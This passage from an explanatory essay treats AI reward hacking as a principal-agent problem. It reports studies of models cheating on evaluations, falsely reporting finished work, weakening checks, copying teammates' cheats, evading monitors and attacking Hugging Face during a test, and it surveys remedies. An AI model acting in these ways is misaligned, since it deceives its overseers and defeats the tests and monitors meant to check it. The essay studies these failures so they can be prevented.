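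In these evaluations, o3 earned no reward because nobody was training it on the scores. METR takes the cheating as evidence of a habit o3 learned in training, where a higher score did bring more reward. That is plausible, but METR tested a finished model and could not compare it with a version without such training. METR also considers that models may treat some tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

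### Looking up the answer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models cybersecurity tasks that require finding a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The tasks are meant to measure skill at the assigned problem, using the flag as a proxy, but a model can sometimes get the flag by going outside the task. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules and the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, 2026) reports that every model checked sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often. When asked afterwards, the models described their attempts as wrong less than half of the time.

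One especially persistent attempt to cheat came on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. An honest model could only have given up, so the case shows how far a model may go when it is stuck, but it is weak evidence of how often models cheat on ordinary tasks.

Many benchmarks use problems whose solutions are already on the internet. According to Rogero, Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max to fix bugs in real software. Another AI model judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known fix rather than working one out. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI found some models using search tools to look up the answers to benchmark questions. Their performance fell by about 15 percent when Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks.

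An employer who needs a bug fixed might be delighted to learn that a fix was already published. Looking it up is a problem only because the evaluator wants to know whether the model can fix bugs that nobody has fixed before. These figures therefore show that benchmark scores overstate ability, but not that the models would let down an ordinary user.

There is also some evidence from ordinary use. According to Rogero, the research group Transluce examined real coding sessions and found high rates of two kinds of misconduct: overstating how well a task had gone, and weakening the checks on the agent's work. It rated the misconduct as severe in nearly 2 percent of the sessions. No test was scoring these sessions, so the proxy was presumably the user's impression that the work was finished. An agent can improve that impression with a false report as easily as with good code.

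### The Gray Swan tracker and CheatBench

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares how often AI agents misbehave. One of its 17 benchmarks covers reward hacking, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* defines as exploiting loopholes to score well without completing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate of any model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

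According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that the cheating rate should be very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If an agent had 100 opportunities a day and a 0.8 percent chance of cheating on each, independent of the others, it would cheat at least once on 55 percent of days.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from September, reports higher rates of cheating. It tested agents in ten categories of work, from mathematical research to board games. Most environments have a task that the agent is supposed to do by itself, a planted clue that leads to the answer, and a specific action that counts as cheating. Finding the clue does not count unless the agent uses it.

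In one environment, the agent is prompted to design a protein that binds to a target so that a manager can assess the agent's ability. The proxy is a program that accepts or rejects each design, and an old log file shows where a colleague's designs are. After the program rejected seven of its designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at the colleague's work because doing so would misrepresent its abilities, but it opened the file in its next step.

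Three models appear in the published results of both benchmarks.

| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Both benchmarks put Claude Opus 5.5 far below the other two models, so the large differences between models are probably real, but the exact rates are much less reliable. CheatBench did not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, but it gave the earlier GPT-6 Astra a rate of 47 percent. OpenAI may have improved the model between versions, or Gray Swan's scenarios may offer fewer temptations. GPT-6 Astra's rate ranged from zero in software engineering to 100 percent in tedious calculations, such as factoring a large number without running code. More than half of Claude Opus 5.5's total came from mathematics, where it opened a planted archive of proofs in 62 percent of runs.

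Small changes to the setting also had large effects. Cheating in a chess task fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to ask the agent to show its ability against other players rather than to beat the best chess programs. The same model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated in 42 percent of runs with the agent software of its maker, Meta, and in 97 percent with a general-purpose alternative. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating substantially, which it had not done in METR's test of o3, but it did not reliably stop it.

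Phan and colleagues also found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than several newer ones on the same tasks. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and also acted less often on those they found. Other studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more, and Rogero calls the results mixed.

### How much comes from training

The best way to test whether training on a proxy causes cheating is to compare the same model before and after that training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, did this with four pairs of models whose developers had released both versions. They used eight settings, including these:

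| Setting | Objective | Proxy | What counts as hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Real answers to a set of tasks | A loose check that every task has an answer in the right format | Making up an answer to a task whose file is empty |
| Sales | A correct record of valid sales | Recorded sales compared with a quota | Recording an invalid sale to reach the quota |
| Customer service | A fair picture of customers' satisfaction | Ratings from customers who receive a link | Giving the link less often to angry customers |
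| Programming | Correct code | Tests, one of which expects a wrong answer | Passing every test, including the wrong one |

In all four pairs, the version with more reinforcement learning hacked more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier version had already learned to imitate answers from other reasoning models. On average, hacking rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. The larger rise in coding fits the training, which had included many programming problems.

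Part of the rise came from greater ability, because the earlier versions sometimes completed too little of the data-entry task to have a chance to cheat. The comparison cannot show whether the later models had practised similar hacks in training or had become more determined to score highly in general. But they hacked more in settings outside their training, so the effect was not confined to flawed tests they had seen before.

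More reasoning during a task had a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at two reasoning settings. All six hacked more often overall at the higher setting, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them, and on some tasks the higher setting reduced hacking.

In early 2026, versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. As Rogero recounts, OpenAI traced this to a reward model it had built to encourage a "nerdy" personality. OpenAI wanted a more engaging style, but the reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, so training made the mentions more common. OpenAI then used some of these answers to train later models, which picked up the habit by imitation.

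A flawed proxy does not always lead to reward hacking. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research nonprofit EleutherAI, describes an attempt to produce hacking with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The researchers scored each program with two graders and trained the model on the score from the one with a known weakness. The gap between the two scores, which measured hacking, grew about five times more slowly than the reward. The researchers could not get high rates of hacking in any training run they could afford unless they told the model to look for hacks. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, so the model cannot learn to exploit a flaw unless it happens to find it.

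Developers can also reduce hacking by changing how they train models. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. The model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits changes at several stages of training, including the initial training text and the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. It made these changes together, so the result does not show how much the grading contributed.

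Test design also affects how often models hack. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed past cases of cheating on agent benchmarks and identified eight recurring kinds of flaw. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), simple fixes to the test environment removed 87.7 percent of the hacking, and the models completed just as many tasks. This suggests that most of these hacks happened because the environment made them easy. However, some models that almost never hacked the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman concludes that safety training seems to suppress hacking only when models can find an honest solution.

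### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether learning to cheat on coding tasks also makes a model behave worse elsewhere. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that they knew were open to those cheats. The objective was working code, and the proxy was a passing result, which the model could get by cheating.

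The model learned to cheat, as expected. According to Rogero, it also became far more likely to deceive, to disrupt systems that monitored it, and to sabotage research on AI safety. Nobody had rewarded it for any of these. Anthropic then trained it further on human feedback, which removed the misconduct from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model could still earn reward by cheating, but this led to much less of the other misconduct. Anthropic calls this inoculation prompting. Rogero argues that a model with permission to cheat is still following instructions when it cheats, so training does not reward it for breaking them. Researchers do not fully understand the effect, and later work has found that the protection is incomplete.

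This comparison separates the effect of the proxy from the effect of the instructions unusually well. The flawed tests rewarded the same behaviour in both cases, so the reward alone cannot explain the spread. Much of the difference came from what the model had been told about that behaviour. The study shows less about how often ordinary training causes such problems, because the researchers chose tasks with known flaws and told the model about the cheats beforehand. EleutherAI's results suggest that this help can matter a great deal.

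Misconduct can also spread without reinforcement learning. The post *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models trained to imitate examples of hacking that did only minor harm. Their rate of successful hacking on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. When the examples included no human oversight, hacking that required the model to get around oversight still rose from 23 to 50 percent. The tasks were all artificial and similar in structure, so the models did not have to generalize very far. The starting rates were also high, so the examples strengthened an existing tendency.

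### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, where each agent can read the others' work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on whether agents in such teams copy one another's cheating. The experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked. About 80 percent of these agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

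Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The objective was to write correct code or report that the test was wrong, and the proxy was passing all the visible tests. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Cheating meant breaking these instructions to pass the faulty test.

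Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents got this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who got neither the sentence nor any earlier work to read. The sentence in effect disclosed the payment rule. Cheating was still forbidden, but agents could now see that the system would not enforce the ban.

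In later rounds, 94 percent of the agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap may come from the problems themselves, since a problem that led one agent to cheat would probably lead the next to cheat too. For a fairer comparison, Vaid also planted cheats in the record of earlier work.

| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
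|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

A teammate's cheat shows an agent a method that works and suggests that the system tolerates it. Vaid separated these two effects by showing agents the same code with different labels. Agents copied cheats more often when the system had accepted them, but many also copied cheats it had rejected. With gpt-5.6-luna, 96 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68 percent still copied it when told in one added line that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

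Cheating carried over to a new problem only within the same conversation. On a second problem with no earlier work in view, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if it had not.

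Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, but the system did not label any code as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, in networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others.

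None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so a cheat in the network does not always spread, and two problems are too few to show when it will. Seeing honest teammates fail may also have caused some of the cheating on the first problem. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those who saw no earlier work.

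No model's weights changed during these experiments, so the instructions, the example of other agents and the faulty test can explain why one group of agents cheated more than another, but training on a proxy cannot. Earlier training probably determined how readily each model responded to these influences, which would help to explain why Claude Opus 5.5 behaved so differently. The faulty test also limits how far the results apply to ordinary work. When Vaid added a note saying that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86 to 44 percent for gpt-4.1, so some agents may have cheated partly because they thought the test accurately reflected what the user wanted.

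### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. The evaluation used a score as a proxy for their skill on the assigned problems. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than steal the answers.

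This is the most serious known case of agents pursuing a proxy instead of their task. Their motive is consistent with a habit of looking for whatever produces a high score, which training on scores could have created. But an agent told to do well on a test also has a reason to find out how the test is marked, so the motive alone cannot show whether the training or the instructions mattered more.

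## Where training differs from paying

AI alignment looks like a principal-agent problem because a developer wants useful work, cannot check all of it, and gets a system that pursues a high score instead. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes this case for groups in which people give tasks to language models, or models give tasks to one another. It cites evidence that models deceive people and pursue goals of their own, such as self-preservation.

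Written out, the argument has four premises:

- The principal cannot specify or measure everything it wants.
- The agent knows or does things that the principal cannot see.
- The agent has goals of its own that conflict with the principal's.
- The agent accepts the payment rule, and responds to it, because it wants the pay.

All four are usually true of an employee. They fit an AI system less evenly, and the fit changes once training is over.

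### Gaps that people fill for themselves

The premise about incomplete specification carries over most easily. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find an AI equivalent for most of the reasons contracts have gaps. Neither contract drafters nor reward designers can foresee every event. Lawyers leave out terms that a court could not verify, much as designers leave out qualities that no known method can train a system to produce. Both may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to revise the terms when they know more.

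The important difference, in their view, is that law and custom in effect add terms to a worker's contract but not to a robot's reward. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase to avoid having to pay for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot that learned the job in an empty room, with a reward for each box, has no such reason to avoid the vase and ignores it.

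A fixed rule against breaking things would not solve this. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently, nobody will mind a broken vase, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest building systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and assign a lower value to those actions.

Language models have since learned from human writing to predict much of what a contract leaves unwritten. When o3 cheated in METR's tests, it knew the unwritten term but broke it. A worker who does this may lose wages or their reputation, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that such penalties are hard to apply to a machine. They would rather build in something like guilt, which would change the agent instead of the contract.

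### A contract the agent cannot refuse

An employer has to offer terms that a worker will accept, but a model in training cannot turn down its reward function, so the participation constraint does not apply. The fixed sum *a* in the linear payment rule therefore serves no purpose. The training method described earlier rescales the scores within each group of answers, so doubling every score and adding 10 would not affect training.

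The piece rate b therefore has no direct equivalent in this method either. A developer who wants a stronger incentive trains longer or lets the policy move further from where it started. (Some other methods subtract a penalty for moving, so the size of the reward relative to that penalty matters.) The weights of different qualities in the score still matter, because they determine how far the proxy points away from the objective.

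The two classic obstacles to making the agent the residual claimant, lack of money and dislike of risk, also disappear. A model has no savings to exhaust, so the developer can set penalties of any size. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward without adjusting for risk. If random scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average over 100 independent attempts has a standard deviation of 0.03. Noise slows training, but the developer does not have to insure anyone against it.

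The tradeoff between effort and insurance is therefore of little use to AI developers. The theory of distortion is more useful because it applies even to agents who are rich and do not mind risk.

Developers can also find out more about a model than an employer can about a worker. They can inspect the network, often read the model's written reasoning, run thousands of copies on the same problem and retrain the model if they dislike the results. They can test how the same model would behave under a different reward, while an employer never learns what a worker would have done on the same day under a different bonus. Hidden information is still a problem, because nobody can yet read a model's intentions reliably from its network, and models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

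### Does a trained system seek its reward?

A worker has goals before anyone offers a bonus and still has them when the bonus ends. In Kenya, schools that had been offered prizes lost their advantage on the prize formula once the prizes stopped. Training changes a model's policy, so its effects can outlast the reward. In METR's evaluations, o3 cheated even when it received no reward for doing so.

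Reward works more like selective breeding than like wages, because it reinforces some of the behaviors a model already produces, much as a breeder keeps the calmest dogs from each litter. A model has to exploit a loophole before reward can reinforce doing so, which is why EleutherAI's researchers had trouble producing reward hacking. An employee, by contrast, can read a new bonus scheme and spot the loophole on the first day.

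Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that AI seems to differ critically from human agents because it has no goals before its designer sets them, so the AI and its designer should in principle want the same thing. But they think the two come into conflict as soon as the reward differs from what people value. The system then increases its reward while leaving people worse off, even if it has no plan to resist them. A more capable system might also try to stop its designer from correcting the reward. The designer might then have to compensate it for accepting the correction, as parties to a contract do when they renegotiate.

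In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner challenged the idea that trained systems seek reward. Suppose somebody presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and these are probably about trash and bins. The robot may later work out that the button changes its behaviour, but it won't necessarily want to press it. If it already aims to put trash away, it would expect pressing the button to turn it into a robot that presses buttons, so it would leave the button alone. Turner points out that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that care about their genes.

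Critics reply that this covers only some kinds of learning. A system that plans by predicting future reward, as people partly do, may well aim at reward. Language models also learn the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. Turner has accepted the point about language models and, since 2022, has come to consider reward-seeking more likely. But Turner still distinguishes finding an unintended way to pass a task, which models often do, from valuing the reward itself. By this definition, a true reward optimizer would reliably choose the reward over finishing the task if it could have only one.

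The best evidence so far comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety group, and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took advantage of developers' ability to copy a model. They trained two copies of the same version of o3, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores the model) rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

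| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points as reinforcement learning continued. In coding tests, the later versions also sided more with the grader on style, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little. A different model that had learned to hack its rewards followed the grader more than twice as strongly as the original did.

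The o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures do not show how released models behave. The earlier version's results are also hard to interpret, because both sets of documents made it break fewer promises than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. The experiment does not meet Turner's definition either, since breaking the promise also finished the task. But the experiment does show that reinforcement learning can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about the scoring, much as an employee acts on the terms of a bonus. For such a model, the premise that the agent responds because it wants the pay is closer to true than Turner's original argument suggests.

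### Acting as if

Wang and Huang try to avoid the question of motive by assuming only that an agent in their multitask model behaves as if it maximises the weighted sum. Economists defend models of consumers in the same way. The assumption is testable, because if an agent's choices under different budgets and costs are consistent in a certain sense, some objective would explain them all.

This may be enough to predict how an agent will divide its effort in situations like those already observed, but it helps much less when the scoring changes or stops. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model seeking the grader's approval and a model pursuing the intended goal behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The same "as if" objective would therefore fit both models.

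It also makes λ, the share of behaviour driven by the evaluation, hard to measure. Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing what an agent does with and without evaluation. This works for an employee who relaxes when the supervisor leaves, but a model that had learned to write needlessly long answers might write them whether or not it was being evaluated. The estimate of λ would then be zero, as if the model had fully absorbed what its principal wanted.

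### How much harm can an agent do?

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI makes society much better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or few complaints to the police. In this scenario, these proxies gradually diverge from what people want, some AI systems come to seek influence, and people lose control.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) argues that this conflicts with decades of research on agents. His argument concerns agency rents, the extra income that agents earn because others cannot see everything they know and do. The tax collector who alone knew that the year was good earned such a rent. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and according to Hanson they typically find that agency rents and losses are modest. They attribute these to hidden actions, noisy results and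 collusion among agents, but have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Hanson suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch would probably do better with abler ministers, and says that anyone who expects AI to be radically different should have to explain why.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature in 2020, with help from several economists, and concluded that it provides little evidence either way. Christiano's scenario does not require unusually large rents, because AI systems could collect ordinary ones and later use them to gain power. Agency theory does not predict what agents do with their earnings. Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out the surprise involved in a sudden accident. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the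 agent.

Hanson replied that one can dismiss any theory by pointing to its assumptions. He added that real employers often don't know what their staff can do, and if that caused many important failures, economists would have had good reason to model it. Another AI researcher, Stuart Armstrong, argued that rents stay modest partly because courts and rivals catch agents who cheat, and that people cannot count on courts and rivals to restrain powerful AI.

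The earlier example of support staff, who could close more tickets by splitting complaints, shows how much depends on what the principal knows. Suppose different groups of staff are equally good at solving problems, but some have found better ways to split complaints. A company that knows about the splitting chooses the best piece rate given that behavior, while one that has never thought of it pays 1 per ticket, which would be ideal if solving problems were the only way to close tickets.

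| Extra tickets per unit of effort spent splitting | Best rate if the company knows | Surplus if it knows | Surplus if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −49.5 |

The informed company can always cut the rate to zero, so it loses at most the 0.5 it could have gained, however ingenious its staff become. The uninformed company's loss grows as its staff become more ingenious. We would expect Hanson's modest losses from models with informed principals, and Carlier and Davidson are right that these models cannot rule out the results in the last column.

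A real company would soon notice the number of tickets and change the rule. Human agency failures probably stay limited partly because principals notice them and change the terms. Hanoi could cancel its rat bounty, and the British government could rewrite its convict contracts, though too late for the people who had died on the Second Fleet. Whether people will notice an AI system's failures while they can still reverse them depends on facts about AI that agency theory does not cover.

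### When the AI company is the agent

People who pay for an AI service are paying a company. The company has goals, can lose money and can turn down business, so the theory of payment rules applies to it directly.

Most providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) treats the user as the principal and the provider as the agent. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, and a dishonest provider could report four and charge twice as much, while the user sees the same word. In the usual theory, the principal designs the contract, but here the provider sets the payment rule, so the user has little power to improve it.

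Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that if the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens, only a price proportional to the number of characters removes the incentive to misreport. The provider would then earn nothing extra by splitting "Damascus" differently. It would still earn more from a longer answer, and it controls the instructions and settings that affect length. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 15 services that sell access to OpenAI's models and found signs of deliberately lengthened output in 7. They stress that this does not prove dishonesty, because they could not see inside the services.

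Many models also produce reasoning that the user pays for but cannot read. *Token Inflation* (2026) examined three proposed methods for auditing token counts and found that all of them depend on evidence from the provider. In the most permissive setting, a provider could overstate hidden reasoning by an average of 1,469 percent without detection, turning a $100 charge into about $1,569. These figures are not evidence that any provider has done this.

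A price per token rewards providers for skimping on quality as well as for padding the text. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) points out that a provider can secretly use a cheaper, worse model. If a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $6 to produce with the promised model but $2 with the cheaper one, the switch doubles the profit from $4 to $8. The paper proposes paying according to the quality of the text.

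Some companies already charge by result. Intercom, a software company, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its customer-service agent, Fin, resolves. The goal is to solve the customer's problem, but Intercom also counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, as Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. That includes customers who leave because they are frustrated.

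Suppose Fin answers 100 customers. It solves the problem for 60, 15 give up and leave, and 25 ask for a human. Intercom charges $74.25 for 75 of these conversations, including $14.85 for the 15 customers who gave up.

Intercom's rules limit this problem. Fin passes a customer to a human if it detects frustration, and Intercom does not charge for that. Intercom also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, much as the windshield installers had to redo bad work unpaid. But the charge stands if the customer never comes back. Intercom also earns nothing if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer does not reply, so the company has some reason to prefer a quick answer. Sher gives no figures on how often Intercom charges for unsolved problems.

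Fin receives none of the $0.99. The charge can affect its behaviour only through Intercom's decisions, for example if Intercom trained Fin to produce more billable conversations. The measure used for billing would then also be the proxy reward in training, and Fin could learn to end conversations without solving problems, even though it has no use for money.

### Giving a finished agent something to earn

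Personal AI agents now keep the same memory, accounts and permissions for long periods, which makes them a little more like employees. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) proposes giving them something like a salary and promotions. An agent that did well would get a stronger model to run on, more computing time, more memory or more authority to act without asking. Su counts this as an incentive only if the principal can set it and the agent can observe it, it depends on verified results, and it changes what the agent can do or gain. A line in the prompt promising a bonus does not meet these conditions.

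Su tested part of the idea in 240 runs with two language models. Persuasive wording had no detectable effect on success. A policy for allocating resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent. It also raised the total cost to 4.8 times the original, so each success cost about 2.9 times as much. Su calculated that the extra spending gives a better return only where agents would otherwise succeed less than 21 percent of the time.

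This does not show that the models worked harder to earn anything. A carpenter with better tools also gets more done, whether or not the tools were a reward. In a simulation of the full scheme, the rate of gaming fell from 33 to 12 percent, but Su had programmed the simulated agents to respond to bonuses. Su acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the scheme on agents in real use.

Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that some models might respond to such a scheme, but also that a model acting on its beliefs about what earns approval may behave well only where it expects somebody to check. Su also wants the agent's prospects to depend on keeping its identity and memory, because an agent with a future has more reason to work well now. This would also give the agent a reason to avoid replacement, and Su accepts that any such design must limit that motive.

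## Remedies: weaker incentives, better measures and different agents

Su would reward agents only for verified results. A principal that cannot verify enough of what it wants has to change how strongly it rewards the measure, what it measures, how it divides the work, or which agents it chooses.

### Weaker incentives

A lower piece rate gives the agent less to gain from gaming, but also less reason to work. A flat wage, which has no piece rate at all, was the best contract for the kitchen contractor. In less extreme jobs, the best rate is usually low but positive, and the principal gives up some output, such as the extra windshields the auto-glass company got from piece rates. A weaker incentive also doesn't change the agent's priorities, so Baker's mechanic would still work hardest on the wrong cars.

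In training, developers can weaken the incentive by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

training objective = proxy reward − β × KL divergence

Under the policy that maximises this, each answer's probability is its original probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model initially uses a loophole in one answer in 1,000, and the loophole scores 1 while honest answers score 0.5.

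| Size of penalty β | Answers that use the loophole after training |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 12.9% |
| 0.05 | 95.7% |

However, the penalty reaches at most 6.9β, or about 1.4 in the first row, when the model uses the loophole every time. If the loophole scored 10 instead of 1, the model would almost always use it. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which this kind of penalty failed because the proxy's errors were sometimes very large.

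The penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* tries to avoid this by penalising only changes in how the model predicts the words of the question, so its answers can still change. In three tasks where ordinary training produced hacking rates of up to 100 percent, this method kept the rate under 3 percent, and the models were at least as accurate as those trained ordinarily. The results suggest that models learn to hack partly by changing how they represent the task, though the evidence comes from only three tasks.

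Another option is to make the reward level off as the score rises. The method in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* uses the reward model's scores to estimate the probability that an answer is preferred to a reference answer, and rewards the answer accordingly. Under the usual formula for this probability, an answer that scores 2 points above the reference earns 0.88 and one that scores 4 points above earns 0.98, so the model being trained gains little from extreme scores. The method resisted reward hacking through two full passes over the training data. But levelling off doesn't change the order of the answers, so a bad answer with the highest score still earns the highest reward.

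Early stopping is simpler. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, a developer who stopped training when the stronger judge's score peaked would have kept the best version. But the developer needs a second measure, not used in training, to find the peak. Yang and colleagues used the stronger judge only every 20 steps because it cost 20 times as much as the training judge. Early stopping would not have helped the legal reasoning model, which got worse from the first checkpoints.

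### Judgement, audits and monitors

A supervisor can often see what a numerical measure misses, so many firms base part of a bonus on the supervisor's opinion. No court can enforce the promise of such a bonus, because the firm can always claim that the work was poor and keep the money. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy showed in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994) that the firm keeps its word as long as losing its employees' trust would cost it more than the bonus.

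A better objective measure can make a firm worse off by making its promises less credible. Suppose a firm makes 50 a year while employees trust its judgement and would make 40 a year if it had to rely on an objective measure alone. At an interest rate of 10 percent, losing 10 a year for ever costs 100, so the firm will pay a promised bonus of 30 to keep that trust. If a better measure raises the 40 to 48, losing trust costs only 20, which is less than the bonus. Employees then no longer believe the promise, and the firm makes 48 instead of 50.

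The two kinds of measure can also support each other. If the better measure had raised profits with trust to 60 as well, losing trust would have cost the firm 120, and it could have promised a larger bonus. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy show that both outcomes are possible. The supervisor's judgement has to be good, too. In Punjab, adding criteria or leaving the bonus to a committee raised less revenue, and there was little sign that taxpayers were happier.

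An audit replaces general judgement with a check on a sample of the work. The counterpart in training is a monitor, a program that checks for cheating and reduces the reward when it finds any. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), a model learned to write programs for a reward based on passing visible tests, minus a penalty based on a monitor's score. With the penalty, 16 to 17 percent of its attempts passed honestly and also passed a hidden check, compared with 3 to 6 percent without it.

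*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that models can learn to evade a monitor. This happened in *HACKTRACE* with a cruder monitor that judged programs by the words they contained. It detected cheats very well at first, but by step 240 it rated most cheats as less suspicious than honest programs. The model had largely stopped writing comments in its cheating programs, and 46 percent of the programs that passed in training were cheats again.

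The main monitor held up better. After longer training with a full-sized penalty, the model never cheated, whereas it cheated 51 percent of the time under a rival penalty based on self-reports. With the penalty halved, though, the rival did better. The result therefore depends on the size of the penalty as well as the quality of the detector.

Developers can also test the evaluator by comparing its scores with a better measure of the objective. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built detectors for six kinds of reward hacking, one of which flags cases where the proxy reward and the true objective diverge. They tested the detectors on 2,156 episodes (complete attempts at a task) that experts had labelled. The detectors caught 81.7 percent of the hacking, and 78.4 percent of their alarms were correct.

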